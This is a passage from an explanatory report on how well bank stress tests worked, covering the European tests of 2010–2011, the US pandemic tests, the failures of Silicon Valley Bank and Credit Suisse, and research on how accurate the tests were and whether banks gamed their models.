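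The scenario was also mild for Ireland. It assumed that Irish output would fall by 2.1% in 2010 and grow by 1.0% in 2011. In the European Central Bank's reference figures, the default probability of Irish companies rose by 22% from its 2009 level, compared with 61% for the euro area, although Ireland's starting level was already high.

The Irish supervisors made the test harder than CEBS required by adding their own loss rates for property development loans, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*. Matthew Elderfield, the financial regulator, said the test was set at "a severe stress level".

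By late November, Ireland needed a rescue from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. The Irish central bank tested the banks again in early 2011 and told AIB to raise €13.3bn and Bank of Ireland €5.2bn, according to the Department of Finance's *Department Press Release re EU-wide Bank Stress Test* (2011). These figures are not directly comparable with the surpluses of July 2010, because the Irish test had higher capital targets and the economy had had more time to deteriorate. But the authorities were also now freer to report a large shortfall, since the rescue programme included €35bn for the banks. In this respect the Irish test resembled the American test of 2009 more than the European test of 2010.

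### The July 2011 test

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in January 2011 and tried to fix the test. It assumed a deeper recession, with EU output 4 percentage points below the baseline forecast instead of 3, and had banks assume that their borrowing costs would rise. Banks also had to make provisions for government bonds in the banking book.

The new hurdle was a core tier 1 capital ratio of 5%. Core tier 1 was a forerunner of CET1 that left out most hybrids. According to the *2011 EU-wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) by the European Banking Authority (EBA), the banks' tier 1 capital was 17% larger than their core tier 1 capital. A typical bank with a core ratio of 5% would therefore have a tier 1 ratio of about 5.9%, almost the same as the old hurdle. The new hurdle was stricter mainly for banks that relied on hybrids. One of these, a German regional bank, withdrew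 late in the process after the EBA refused to count some of its capital, so the EBA published results for only 90 of the 91 banks.

The results depended heavily on whether the EBA counted capital raised between January and April 2011:

| | Without the new capital | With the new capital |
|---|---|---|
| Banks below 5% | 20 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | €26.8bn | €2.5bn |
| Combined core tier 1 ratio, end of 2012 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
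| Irish banks' core tier 1 ratio, end of 2012 | −0.1% | 9.8% |

The first column suggests that the test could find serious weaknesses. The test projected that the three Irish banks would lose all their core capital. They passed because their announced recapitalisation was large enough to cover the losses. The state had promised to complete it if private investors did not.

The EBA had deliberately given banks until the end of April to strengthen themselves, and together they raised about €50bn, about a third of it from governments. Some of the money would have arrived anyway, especially in Ireland, but part of the purpose of a stress test is to get banks to raise capital before the results come out. The test therefore achieved more than the count of eight failures suggests, though that does not excuse passing banks that failed soon afterwards.

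### Why no government could default

Both tests excluded a default by a member state, the event that investors feared most. In 2010 CEBS argued that the new European Financial Stability Facility, a rescue fund for euro-area governments, gave reassurance that no member state would default. It concluded that the test could not include default losses on bonds in the banking book. The EBA likewise said in 2011 that its approach was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent a default. A test that assumed a default would have contradicted the governments' promise and might have raised borrowing costs for the weakest of them.

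As a compromise, the EBA treated government bonds like other loans. For a bond with the lowest rating short of default, it suggested a default probability of about 36% and a loss of 40% if the bond defaulted. Multiplying the two gives a provision of about 15% of the holding, which is an expected loss, so for the riskiest assets the test measured an average outcome instead of a severe one. In October 2011, three months after the results, euro-area leaders agreed on debt relief for Greece.

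The EBA argued, reasonably, that the direct damage from a Greek default would fall mainly on Greek banks, which held 67% of the tested banks' €98.2bn of Greek government debt. If the tested banks lost half the value of this debt instead of 15%, the extra loss would be about €34bn. Greek banks would bear about €23bn of it, and the other €11bn would be small compared with the tested banks' combined core capital of roughly €1 trillion. The EBA acknowledged that indirect effects could be worse, because investors might stop lending to banks in other countries too.

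### Dexia ran out of funding

Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, had lent heavily to local governments and owned a large portfolio of long-term bonds. It financed much of this with short-term loans from other financial firms and had to keep renewing those loans.

Dexia had €17.0bn of core tier 1 capital and €140.8bn of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, a ratio of 12.1% (Dexia 2011). The ratio fell to 10.4% in the test, still more than twice the hurdle. De Groen notes in *A closer look at Dexia* that the bank ranked 12th of 90, and calls its capital ratios misleading. Government bonds have low or zero risk weights, so a bank can hold many of them and still report a high ratio.

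In autumn 2011, lenders became unwilling to renew Dexia's short-term loans. On 10 October, less than three months after the test results, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break the group up and guarantee up to €90bn of its funding. Belgium bought the group's Belgian retail bank.

Adding a Greek default to the scenario would probably not have changed Dexia's result. The two Belgian banks in the test held about 4% of the Greek government debt, or €3.9bn. Even if all of it had belonged to Dexia and become worthless, Dexia's stressed ratio would have fallen by less than 3 percentage points and stayed above 7%.

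The test missed Dexia mainly because it measured whether a bank's capital could absorb its losses (solvency), not whether the bank could keep borrowing. But losing access to borrowing can itself cause losses. Suppose lenders refuse to renew $30bn of the example bank's $88bn of debts when it falls due. If the bank can sell its loans only at a 20% discount, it has to sell $37.5bn of them to repay the $30bn. It loses $7.5bn of its $12bn of capital, although no borrower has defaulted.

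Other banks and wholesale investors supplied 42% of the tested banks' funding, and more than half of this was due for repayment by the end of 2012. The EBA said it was particularly concerned about such short-term borrowing, but its test assumed only that banks would have to pay more to borrow, not that they would be unable to borrow. Dexia's problems went beyond funding, since Belgium and France had to provide another €5.5bn of capital at the end of 2012.

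### Bankia's loans and the Cypriot banks' Greek bonds

Bankia, which had more property assets than any other Spanish bank, passed with a stressed ratio of 5.4%. In May 2012 the Spanish government nationalised it, and the bank asked for €19bn. Bankia also revised its 2011 result from a €309m profit to a €4.3bn loss. In a 2014 report on European bank supervision, the European Court of Auditors notes that the test had not examined the quality of banks' assets or the collateral behind their loans. If a bank's accounts overstate the value of its loans, they also overstate its capital, so the bank can pass a stress test based on those accounts even under a harsh scenario.

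A consultancy working for the Spanish authorities tested 14 Spanish banking groups in 2012 and estimated that they needed close to €60bn in capital. The European test had found a shortfall of €2.5bn across all of Europe. Spain's economy had worsened since then, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

In Cyprus, the main problem was that the scenario did not include a Greek default. Marfin Popular Bank's capital ratio would have fallen to 3.6% without new capital and 5.3% with it, according to the European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011). Bank of Cyprus ended at 6.2%. Together the two banks held €5.9bn of Greek government debt, which was about 6% of the total in the test and equal to nearly a third of Cyprus's annual output. Popular passed by only 0.3 percentage points, so it would almost certainly have failed a test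 that included a default.

Greece imposed large losses on its private bondholders in early 2012. That June, Cyprus put €1.8bn into Popular and asked for European help. Under the €10bn rescue agreed in March 2013, the authorities closed Popular and turned part of the large deposits at Bank of Cyprus into shares.

The auditors also list banks that failed later. The Dutch government nationalised SNS in early 2013, and Slovenia put about €2.4bn into its two biggest banks at the end of that year. These cases are weaker evidence against the test, because a bank's condition can change a lot in 18 months or more.

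### Would a higher hurdle have worked?

A different hurdle would have caught some of these banks. The EBA's 2011 results, including the new capital, allow a simple check:

| Core tier 1 hurdle | Banks that would fail, of 90 | Later-rescued banks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (actual) | 8 | None of those below |
| 6% | 24 | Bankia, Marfin Popular |
| 7% | 42 | Bankia, Marfin Popular, Bank of Cyprus |
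| 9% | 65 | Bankia, Marfin Popular, Bank of Cyprus, SNS |

A 6% hurdle would have been useful, and one of 6.3% would also have failed Bank of Cyprus. But a 7% hurdle would have failed nearly half the banks in the test, and Dexia would have passed even at 9%. Raising the hurdle makes up for moderate errors elsewhere in the test, but not for a risk that the test leaves out.

The banks' failures had different causes, so no single repair would have been enough:

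| Part of the test | Weakness | Clearest case | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | No government default | Cypriot banks | Include a default |
| Model | Trusted banks' accounts | Bankia | Inspect the loans first |
| Hurdle | Too close to failure | Bankia, Marfin Popular | Require 6% or more |
| Scope | Capital but not access to funding | Dexia | Test a withdrawal of funding |
| Politics | No common backstop | Irish banks in 2010 | Arrange shared money in advance |

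The political weakness made the others harder to fix. In 2010 CEBS said that the European rescue fund could not give money directly to banks. It could lend only to a government, which could then support its banks as part of a wider rescue programme. A government already struggling to borrow would therefore have had to admit that its banks needed money it might not have. That admission could have reduced the value of its bonds, which its own banks owned in large amounts. The United States did not have this problem in 2009, when the Treasury was ready to provide capital to banks that needed it.

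The EBA was also too weak to overrule national supervisors. Its 15 reviewers for the 2011 test, ten of them on loan from national authorities, had to check 91 banks during a four-month exercise, without direct access to the banks. The EBA's board consists of the heads of the national supervisors, who are required by law to act only in the interest of the EU. When the auditors later attended a board meeting, they found that most members stated national positions.

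In its reply to the auditors, quoted by FIRSTonline, the EBA blamed the design of the monetary union, which had neither integrated supervision nor a common financial safety net. This is a fair explanation for the lack of a backstop and for much of the test's leniency. It is less convincing for the missing funding test, because supervisors did not need a common fund to ask banks what they would do if short-term lenders withdrew.

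### Could investors run their own tests?

The strongest defence of the European tests is that they gave investors the data to replace the official scenario with their own. In 2010 banks published their holdings of each European government's debt, divided between the trading and banking books. CEBS argued that this allowed a full assessment of the banks' capital. The 2011 disclosures added the bonds' maturities and exposures through derivatives, and the EBA said they would let investors try other methods and scenarios.

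The defence works well for one part of AIB's 2010 result. AIB published that it held €4.1bn of Irish government debt, all of it in the banking book, where the test applied no price fall. An investor could apply the test's own 12.8% fall for Irish bonds and get a loss of about €530m. This is more than AIB's €352m surplus, so AIB would have failed on its Irish bonds alone. Investors could not have done this simple calculation without the disclosure.

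AIB's largest losses came from its loans, and the data on government bonds could not show how many of those loans would default. Bankia's investors faced a worse problem because its accounts were wrong. Dexia's lenders could look up its bonds, but each still had to guess whether the others would keep lending, and more information could even make a run start sooner.

Publication did not protect the test's reputation either. The 2010 results calmed markets at first, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. But after the Irish rescue, Prosser wrote in *The stress tests that meant nothing* that the exercise seemed to have undermined confidence in Europe's banks. The disclosures were probably the most useful product of the two tests because outsiders could use them to correct for a lenient scenario, but they could not fix unreliable loan values or stop lenders from withdrawing funding.

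### The capital exercise of late 2011

In its next exercise, the EBA asked banks to value their government bonds at September 2011 market prices and to reach a core tier 1 ratio of 9% by June 2012. It did not include a recession scenario. Using market prices avoided the argument about default, since the prices already reflected investors' fears. The exercise covered 71 banks, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* (2011).

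In December, the EBA's capital exercise put the shortfall at €114.7bn (Agence Europe, *EBA says European banks need extra €115 billion*, 2011). The stress test five months earlier had found €2.5bn. The capital exercise did not assume any recession losses, so the difference comes mainly from its higher hurdle and its treatment of bonds.

The exercise led banks to strengthen their capital by more than €200bn, including €116bn at 27 banks that had started with a shortfall. The Court of Auditors says the exercise also helped restore confidence, citing a steady rise in European financial shares afterwards. The rise is weak evidence, because the European Central Bank was also giving banks large three-year loans at low rates.

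### Later European reforms

Regulators next began checking banks' accounts before applying a scenario. In 2014, before taking over supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities, the European Central Bank reviewed 130 banks and found that they had overstated the value of their assets by €48bn. The stress test that followed started from the corrected figures. Together, the review and the test found a capital shortfall of €25bn across 25 banks, about half of which had already raised enough capital to cover their share. Money and Banking's *Are European Stress Tests Stressful Enough?* (2016) says the test was generally well received, though some scepticism remained.

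The euro area also created a bank-financed fund to help deal with failing banks. This gave supervisors some common money, which they had lacked in 2010 and 2011, but deposit insurance remained national.

In 2016 the EBA dropped the pass mark, and supervisors were to use the results when they reviewed each bank's capital. AIB's capital ratio fell to 4.3% in that test, below the 5.5% that investors and regulators typically expected, but without a pass mark The Irish Times could not report that the bank had failed. Removing the pass mark avoids treating a bank at 5.4% as safe and one at 4.9% as unsafe, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a supervisor has acted on a bad result.

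Critics still found the scenarios too mild. Money and Banking pointed out that European share prices fell by a little over 25% in the 2016 test, compared with more than 40% in the Bank of England's scenario and 51% in the Federal Reserve's. According to EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble*, the EU's auditors said in 2019 that the shocks in the 2018 test were milder than those of the 2008 crisis and that the EBA still relied heavily on national supervisors.

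The 2025 test was much harsher than the one in 2010. Its 64 banks had projected losses of €547bn, which reduced their combined CET1 ratio by about 3.7 percentage points, to about 12%. The 91 banks in the 2010 test had slightly larger projected losses, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.1 points. But the EU-wide test still measures capital, and supervisors rely on separate liquidity rules and reviews to judge whether a bank could survive withdrawals like those that caused Dexia to fail.

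## What the pandemic and the 2023 bank failures revealed

By early 2020, US supervisors had been testing large banks for about a decade without a severe recession to check the tests against. The pandemic then caused one within weeks. Three years later, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed in the same month, although both reported more capital than the rules required.

### The 2020 scenario and the real recession

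The Federal Reserve published its 2020 stress test scenario in early February. In that scenario, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020), unemployment would rise to 10%, and GDP would fall by 8.5%, share prices by 50% and house prices by about 25%. Actual unemployment jumped from 3.5% in February to 14.7% in April. Output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, slightly more than in the scenario and much faster. But unemployment averaged only 6.8% in the last quarter of 2020, and house and share prices ended the year higher than they started. Unemployment therefore peaked higher than in the scenario, but the recession was far shorter and caused no lasting fall in asset prices.

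Nobody knew this in April 2020, when the Federal Reserve wrote three new scenarios for what it called a sensitivity analysis. One had a rapid, V-shaped recovery. Another was U-shaped, with unemployment staying near its peak for several quarters. The third was W-shaped, with a second wave of the virus causing another recession. Staff also assumed that corporate loans had grown by 12%, because companies were drawing on their credit lines. For borrowers in industries such as travel and retail, staff cut credit ratings by one letter grade.

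| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Fall in GDP | Loan losses | Lowest combined CET1 ratio | Lowest ratio, bank at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 10.0% | 8.5% | $430bn | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| V-shaped | 19.5% | 10.0% | $560bn | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| U-shaped | 15.6% | 13.8% | $700bn | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| W-shaped | 16.0% | 12.4% | $680bn | 7.7% | 4.8% |

(The 33 banks started with a combined ratio of 12.0%. The ratios leave out dividends.)

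The V-shaped scenario had the highest unemployment of the three new scenarios but the smallest losses, because more borrowers can get through a few months without work than a year. Peak unemployment, which the Federal Reserve sets first when designing a scenario, is therefore an incomplete measure of severity. The W-shaped scenario left banks with the least capital, even though its losses were slightly smaller than in the U-shaped one, because banks would still be setting money aside at the end of the test for heavy losses in the following year.

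### Payout limits and a second test

The Federal Reserve Board (2020) released the results of both exercises on 25 June, but published the sensitivity analysis only for the banks as a group. In *Large bank strength during the COVID financial shock*, Feldman and Schmidt (2022) note that the capital ratios of eight of the 33 banks fell to 4.8% or lower in the W-shaped scenario, close to the 4.5% minimum even before paying dividends. The Board also banned share buybacks for the third quarter, limited dividends and told every bank to submit a new capital plan.

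The February scenario still set the banks' first stress capital buffers. The Federal Reserve ran a second full test with updated scenarios later in 2020 but, as Tarullo points out, did not use it to set capital requirements either. In December the Board relaxed the payout limits. Lael Brainard voted against this because the projected losses brought several large banks very close to the minimum.

Tarullo thinks the Federal Reserve responded too slowly. The rules allowed it to demand new capital plans in March and restart the test with a scenario based on the pandemic. Instead it continued for months with a scenario it admitted was out of date. Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision, said there was not enough time to restart before the usual June deadline. Tarullo attributes the decision largely to bureaucratic routine, though he mentions a more cynical explanation, that the Federal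 Reserve wanted to let banks keep paying dividends. Its chair, Jerome Powell, had warned in 2019 that the tests could become "a compliance exercise" if they did not evolve. Money and Banking's *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress* quotes Jeremy Stein, a former governor, as saying in June 2020 that this had more or less happened.

The delay did little harm. The largest banks had already suspended buybacks on their own, and the 21 largest US banks bought back only $0.4bn of shares in the second quarter, compared with $31bn in the first. But they kept paying dividends, and they could have resumed buybacks at any time. Lack of time is also a weak excuse, since the Federal Reserve took less than three months to design three scenarios and estimate their effects on 33 banks.

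### Did capital or government support save the banks?

Large banks came through 2020 with few losses and higher capital ratios. In November the Federal Reserve called them a source of strength for the economy, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Feldman and Schmidt (2021), in *Government fiscal support protected banks from huge losses during the COVID-19 crisis*, argue that this leaves out the main reason. Using data since 1985, they estimated how US banks' loan losses normally follow unemployment:

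loss rate = 0.07 + 0.93 × last quarter's loss rate + 0.29 × rise in unemployment

Unemployment rose by 9.3 percentage points in the second quarter of 2020, so the formula predicts a rise in the annual loss rate on loans from 0.53% to about 3.3%. The rate actually rose to 0.56%. For the last three quarters of the year, the formula predicts losses of $169bn, but banks lost $38bn. Feldman and Schmidt attribute most of the difference to relief payments and loans that let households and companies keep paying their debts.

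Government support also helped reduce unemployment. If unemployment had instead risen to 15%, predicted losses would have been $270bn, about $230bn more than banks actually lost. The 2020 stress test projected another $95bn of losses from a market panic, which the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes may have prevented. Adding the $230bn and the $95bn gives a total benefit of about $325bn.

This is probably too high an estimate of loan losses in those nine months. Many of the unemployed were on temporary layoff, so they were less likely to default than the unemployed in an ordinary recession. Lenders also let some borrowers postpone payments, which may have delayed losses instead of preventing them. But a recession without support could have lasted well beyond 2020.

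At the end of 2019, the 21 largest US banks had $1,050bn of CET1 capital, a ratio of 11.5%. If they had borne the whole $325bn with no income to offset it, their combined ratio would still have been about 8%. This supports the claim in the Financial Services Forum's *Large Bank Resiliency During an Economic Crisis* that its members' capital would have held up without government help, at least for the first nine months. But some banks were weaker than the combined ratio suggests, and in the W-shaped scenario a quarter of the banks tested ended up close to the minimum. Capital would probably have kept most large banks solvent in 2020, while government support prevented the long recession that would have endangered the rest.

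The rise in capital ratios is weaker evidence of the banks' strength. The 21 banks bought back $77bn of shares in the second half of 2019 but only $0.6bn in the second half of 2020, when buybacks were banned. Feldman and Schmidt calculate that if buybacks had continued at the earlier level, the banks' capital ratio at the end of 2020 would have been 11.5%, the same as a year before, instead of 12.4%.

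### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. As money poured into technology, deposits grew and SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure, the bank put 55% of its assets into securities, compared with 25% at similar banks. Many of these were mortgage bonds that would not mature for ten years or more. The US government or its agencies backed the bonds, so they carried little risk of default.

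The risk came from rising interest rates. The bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so they lost roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point that market rates rose. Accounting rules let banks value such bonds at cost, so these losses did not reduce SVB's reported capital. Smaller banks, including SVB, could also exclude from regulatory capital their losses on "available-for-sale" bonds, which they might sell early.

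| SVB's capital at the end of 2022 | Amount | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $13.7bn | 12.1% |
| After losses on available-for-sale bonds | $11.8bn | 10.4% |
| After losses on all bonds | About −$3bn | About −3% |

The first two rows come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Regulation*. The last row also subtracts the loss of more than $15bn on held-to-maturity bonds reported in MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), ignoring tax. That row overstates the damage if depositors stay, because a bank that can keep borrowing from them cheaply can wait for its bonds to mature.

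SVB's depositors had little reason to stay, since deposit insurance did not cover 94% of their money and many knew each other through shared investors. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21bn of bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and planned to raise $2.25bn from investors. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and SVB expected to lose over $100bn more on 10 March. The two sums came to about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual had lost $19bn over 16 days in 2008. California's bank regulator closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

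### Why no supervisory test caught it

SVB never took a supervisory stress test. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold for the stricter large-bank rules from $50bn of assets to $250bn, and the Federal Reserve then chose to apply some of them to banks with at least $100bn. SVB passed $100bn in June 2021. A bank did not have to take the test until the second calendar year after crossing the threshold, and banks of SVB's size took it only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test was due in 2024. Under the old rules, its first test would have been in 2020.

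An earlier test would probably have missed the problem. The scenarios in those years combined a recession with low or falling interest rates. In the 2020 scenario, the ten-year Treasury yield fell to 0.7%, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The test also valued held-to-maturity bonds at cost, as Tarullo notes, so it would have left out the largest losses even if rates had risen.

Suppose a bank holds $50bn of such bonds, paid for with deposits that earn no interest. Market rates rise by three percentage points, and the bank has to start paying its depositors 1%. Over the nine quarters of a stress test, that interest costs the bank $1.1bn. The bonds also lose about $9bn in market value, but a test that values them at cost counts only the $1.1bn. If the bank also has loans whose rates rise with the market, the test could even project higher profits.

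For this reason, Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute argued that a rising-rate scenario would not necessarily have increased SVB's capital requirement. Feldberg (2024), a Yale researcher and former Federal Reserve analyst, told Congress that Covas "may have been talking his book, but he has a point". SVB itself expected in early 2022 that higher rates would raise its net interest income, and it was October before it told supervisors to expect a fall. A supervisor's income model might well have produced the same wrong forecast.

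Feldberg thinks a different test would have worked. Under the Basel Committee's standard for interest-rate risk, a bank revalues everything it owns and owes as if rates had suddenly changed, and supervisors should act if the loss exceeds 15% of its tier 1 capital. By SVB's own published estimates, a two-point rise in rates would have reduced its economic value by 22% at the end of 2020 and by 35% a year later. These are percentages of economic value, not tier 1 capital, so the comparison with the limit is approximate. The United States never adopted the standard, which would have singled out SVB before rates rose, when the bank could still have sold its bonds without large losses.

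Even this test depends on an assumption about how long depositors will stay. In April 2022, SVB was breaching its own limit on interest-rate risk. It responded by assuming that its deposits would last longer, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Executive Summary* of the April 2023 review. In the same period, it removed hedges against rising rates.

### What the supervisors knew

Supervisors had sources of information besides the stress test. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate it was "shocking" that examiners had failed to appreciate the effect of rising rates on SVB's bonds, since the bank reported their market value every quarter. Federal Reserve staff had, however, named SVB as a large firm with significant risks in a February 2023 briefing for the Board, and the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

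SVB also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank has enough cash and easily sold assets to survive heavy withdrawals. It switched to less conservative assumptions, and supervisors accepted its description of the shortfall as "operational". The Federal Reserve Board blames SVB's management first, but also says supervisors were slow to act on what they had found. Supervisory staff reported pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. A stress test with a binding capital requirement might have helped, because the consequence would have been automatic.

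The review also argues that the looser rules of 2018 and 2019 left SVB weaker. The previous rules would have required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stressed withdrawals, and in February 2023 it would have been about $14bn short. Having to close that gap sooner might have made the bank safer, but another $14bn would not have covered even the first day of the run.

### Credit Suisse

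Supervisors ran many tests on Credit Suisse. The Federal Reserve's 2020 test covered 33 companies, including the bank's US arm but not its Swiss parent. The group ended 2022 with a CET1 capital ratio of 14.1% and more liquid assets than the rules required.

Credit Suisse's customers withdrew about 138bn Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022, after years of scandals and losses. In March 2023 bank failures in the United States unsettled investors further, and Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money. The Swiss central bank provided emergency loans, but withdrawals continued. On 19 March the authorities arranged for UBS, its main rival, to buy the bank for 3bn francs.

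The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, concluded in its December 2023 report that Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements but lost the confidence of clients and investors through repeated scandals and management failures. FINMA was partly judging its own work, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised it for granting relief that made the parent company's capital look stronger, so the official ratios may have overstated the bank's capital strength. Still, Credit Suisse resembles Dexia more than SVB, because it lost its funding without a single large loss that a recession scenario could have exposed.

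### Four kinds of miss

| Kind of miss | Clearest case | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bank not covered | SVB, whose first test was due in 2024 | Test fast-growing banks sooner |
| Scenario not considered | The pandemic; rising rates at SVB | Use several scenarios, and write a new one when a shock hits |
| Loss not recognised in the accounts | SVB's held-to-maturity bonds | Use market prices in the test |
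| Loss of confidence | Credit Suisse | Test for withdrawals and arrange emergency lending |

SVB had all four problems, so fixing only one would not have been enough. Testing it in 2020 would have been useful only with a different scenario, and that scenario would have been useful only if the test had used market prices.

The simplest fix is to test more banks. Valuing assets at market prices would require a bank with loyal depositors to hold extra capital against losses it may never suffer. A supervisor could reduce this burden by counting the losses only in proportion to the deposits that customers might withdraw. For SVB, whose depositors were uninsured and closely connected, the supervisor would still have counted most of the losses.

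Loss of confidence is the hardest risk to guard against in advance. SVB would have needed to hold cash or immediately sellable assets equal to about 85% of its deposits to cover the withdrawals it expected over two days without borrowing. A bank required to hold that much could make few loans. Banks therefore depend on borrowing from the central bank in a run, and supervisors can at least test whether they are ready to do so. SVB did not test its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending during 2022, and it did not have the necessary collateral in place. The Federal Reserve Board thinks better preparation would probably not have saved SVB but could have made its failure more orderly.

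### What supervisors changed

In March 2023 the US authorities first responded by guaranteeing all of SVB's deposits. The Federal Reserve also offered banks one-year loans against government-backed bonds, counting the bonds at face value, so that banks would not have to sell them at a loss.

Permanent changes came more slowly. The Federal Reserve Board's *Observations for Federal Reserve Oversight*, the last chapter of the review, suggested examining fast-growing banks before they cross a size threshold and reconsidering how capital rules treat interest-rate risk. It also proposed reverse stress tests and "pre-mortem" exercises, in which supervisors imagine a bank has failed and work out why. According to a summary by Federal Financial Analytics (2023), Barr planned to extend stress testing to more banks, require more banks to count bond losses in their capital, and write liquidity rules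 that better accounted for uninsured deposits. In Switzerland, FINMA asked for the power to fine banks and for rules making individual managers responsible for failures.

The Federal Reserve's 2024 exploratory scenarios included higher interest rates, but those scenarios don't set capital requirements. The part of the test that does would still miss SVB's bond losses, because Treasury yields fall in the main recession scenario and the market shocks apply only to large trading banks.

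## What statistical studies show about accuracy and side effects

Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse show what a stress test can miss, but a few failures are weak evidence of how accurate the tests usually are. Researchers have therefore compared projections with outcomes across dozens of banks. They have also studied whether the results give investors new information and whether tested banks lend less.

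### Why accuracy is hard to measure

The Federal Reserve's 2026 test projects that banks would lose $708bn in a severe recession. That projection may still be right if no such recession comes and they lose far less. Any actual recession will differ from the scenario, as those of 2009 and 2020 did, so simply comparing projected and actual losses would confuse errors in the model with differences in the economy.

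European banks also project their losses in a baseline scenario, and that scenario is usually close to what happens. But projecting losses accurately in an ordinary year doesn't show that a bank can do so in a bad year.

Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017), in *Back-testing European stress tests*, found a way round this problem. Each bank's two projections reveal how strongly it thinks its losses respond to the economy. Suppose a bank expects to lose 0.5% of its loans if the economy grows by 2%, and 1% if the economy shrinks by 1%. If growth turns out to be 1%, the bank's own figures imply a loss of about 0.63%, and researchers can compare that number with the bank's accounts. The equation is

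log[loss rate / (1 − loss rate)] = a + b × c × economy

Here a is the bank's usual level of losses, b is the bank's sensitivity to the economy, and c is the sensitivity of loans in a particular country. "Economy" is a single index that combines growth, inflation and the change in unemployment.

The European test suits this method because each country has its own scenario and banks report projected losses for up to ten countries. The 2014 test supplied almost 6,000 projected loss rates. The American test has no separate scenario for each country, so researchers have much less to work with.

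### How well the European tests predicted losses

Camara and colleagues compared their predictions with the provisions that about 90 banks actually made in 2014 and 2015. They did the same for the 2011 test, using provisions from 2011 and 2012.

| Share of the differences in banks' losses explained | 2014 test | 2011 test |
|---|---|---|
| By baseline projections alone | 29% | 40% |
| By baseline projections and estimated sensitivities | 58% | 42% |
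| Departures from the baseline, by sensitivities | 34% | 7% |

The last row is the best measure of whether a test captured banks' sensitivity to the economy, because it leaves out what the baseline predicted. The 2014 test did fairly well on this measure and the 2011 test did badly. Camara and colleagues credit the improvement to closer checks by the European Central Bank and to the rescue arrangements Europe had set up by then, which made honest results less dangerous. Part of the gap may come from the data, since banks did not publish loss rates by country in 2011.

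The good result for 2014 has limits. The typical bank's predicted loss rate was 0.49% and its actual rate was 0.52%, but the average predicted rate was 0.75% and the average actual rate was 1.15%, because a few banks lost far more than the method predicted. Those banks matter most in a test of whether banks would survive. The comparison also left out 32 banks that had received state support and were shrinking under plans agreed with the European Commission. The typical economy did slightly better than its baseline, with growth 0.24 percentage points higher and unemployment 0.48 points lower. The study therefore shows that losses responded to ordinary economic changes roughly as the banks had predicted, but it can't show that they would do the same in a deep recession.

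Camara and colleagues also found no sign that countries with weak banks got easier scenarios, or that the test favoured large or state-owned banks. But errors in the loss estimates varied by country. Compared with the average bank, Italian banks lost 0.79 percentage points more of their loans than predicted and Spanish banks 0.31 points more, while British banks lost 0.46 points less. For an Italian bank with €100bn of loans, the difference is about €0.8bn a year. A country's expected loan losses correlated modestly with this error (0.38 for household loans and 0.19 for company loans), but chance is unlikely to explain the link.

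### Models that changed with the scenario

European banks run the scenario through their own models, so a bank can reduce its projected losses by changing its model. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs looked for evidence of this at 50 banks that took both the 2014 and 2016 tests. They used Camara and colleagues' method to estimate the models separately for each test. Then they ran each year's models on the other year's scenario and loans.

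| Projected loan losses, adverse scenario | 2014 models | 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 scenario and loans | €254bn | €387bn |
| 2016 scenario and loans | €237bn | €179bn |

The 2014 and 2016 models each projected lower losses for their own year than the other set did. Compared with the 2014 models, the 2016 models cut projected losses for 2016 by about a quarter, but they would have raised those for 2014 by half.

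The banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most between the two tests also gained most from the changes to their models. The scenario came out in February 2016, and the test used the loans that banks held at the end of 2015, so banks could no longer change their loans in response. Without the new models, projected losses would have been higher by an average of 2.8% of a bank's CET1 capital, and by 12% at the 20 banks that benefited most. For the example bank with $12bn of capital, 12% is $1.4bn.

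Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that banks adjusted their models strategically. They checked whether safer loans could explain the model changes, but found no connection between those changes and changes in the share of bad loans. A more innocent explanation is that supervisors compare each bank's estimates with their own benchmark, which could push unusually high and low estimates towards the middle. The 2016 models also predicted actual losses about as well as the 2014 models. But neither point explains why each year's models should project the lowest losses for that year's scenario. The study strengthens the case for having supervisors run the models when the results affect capital requirements.

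### Reasonable losses but too little capital

A test can project losses well and still ask for too little capital. Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2013), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared five American and European tests with a simple estimate based on share prices. It assumes that the stock market falls by at least 40% and calculates how much capital a bank would then lack:

shortfall = k × debt − (1 − k) × (1 − L) × market value

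The market value is what all the bank's shares are worth today, and L is the fraction of that value the bank would lose in the crash. The bank's shares must be worth at least a fraction k of its debt and shares combined. If the example bank has $88bn of debt and a market value of $12bn, would lose half that value in the crash, and k is 8%, its shortfall is 0.08 × 88 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 12, or about $1.5bn.

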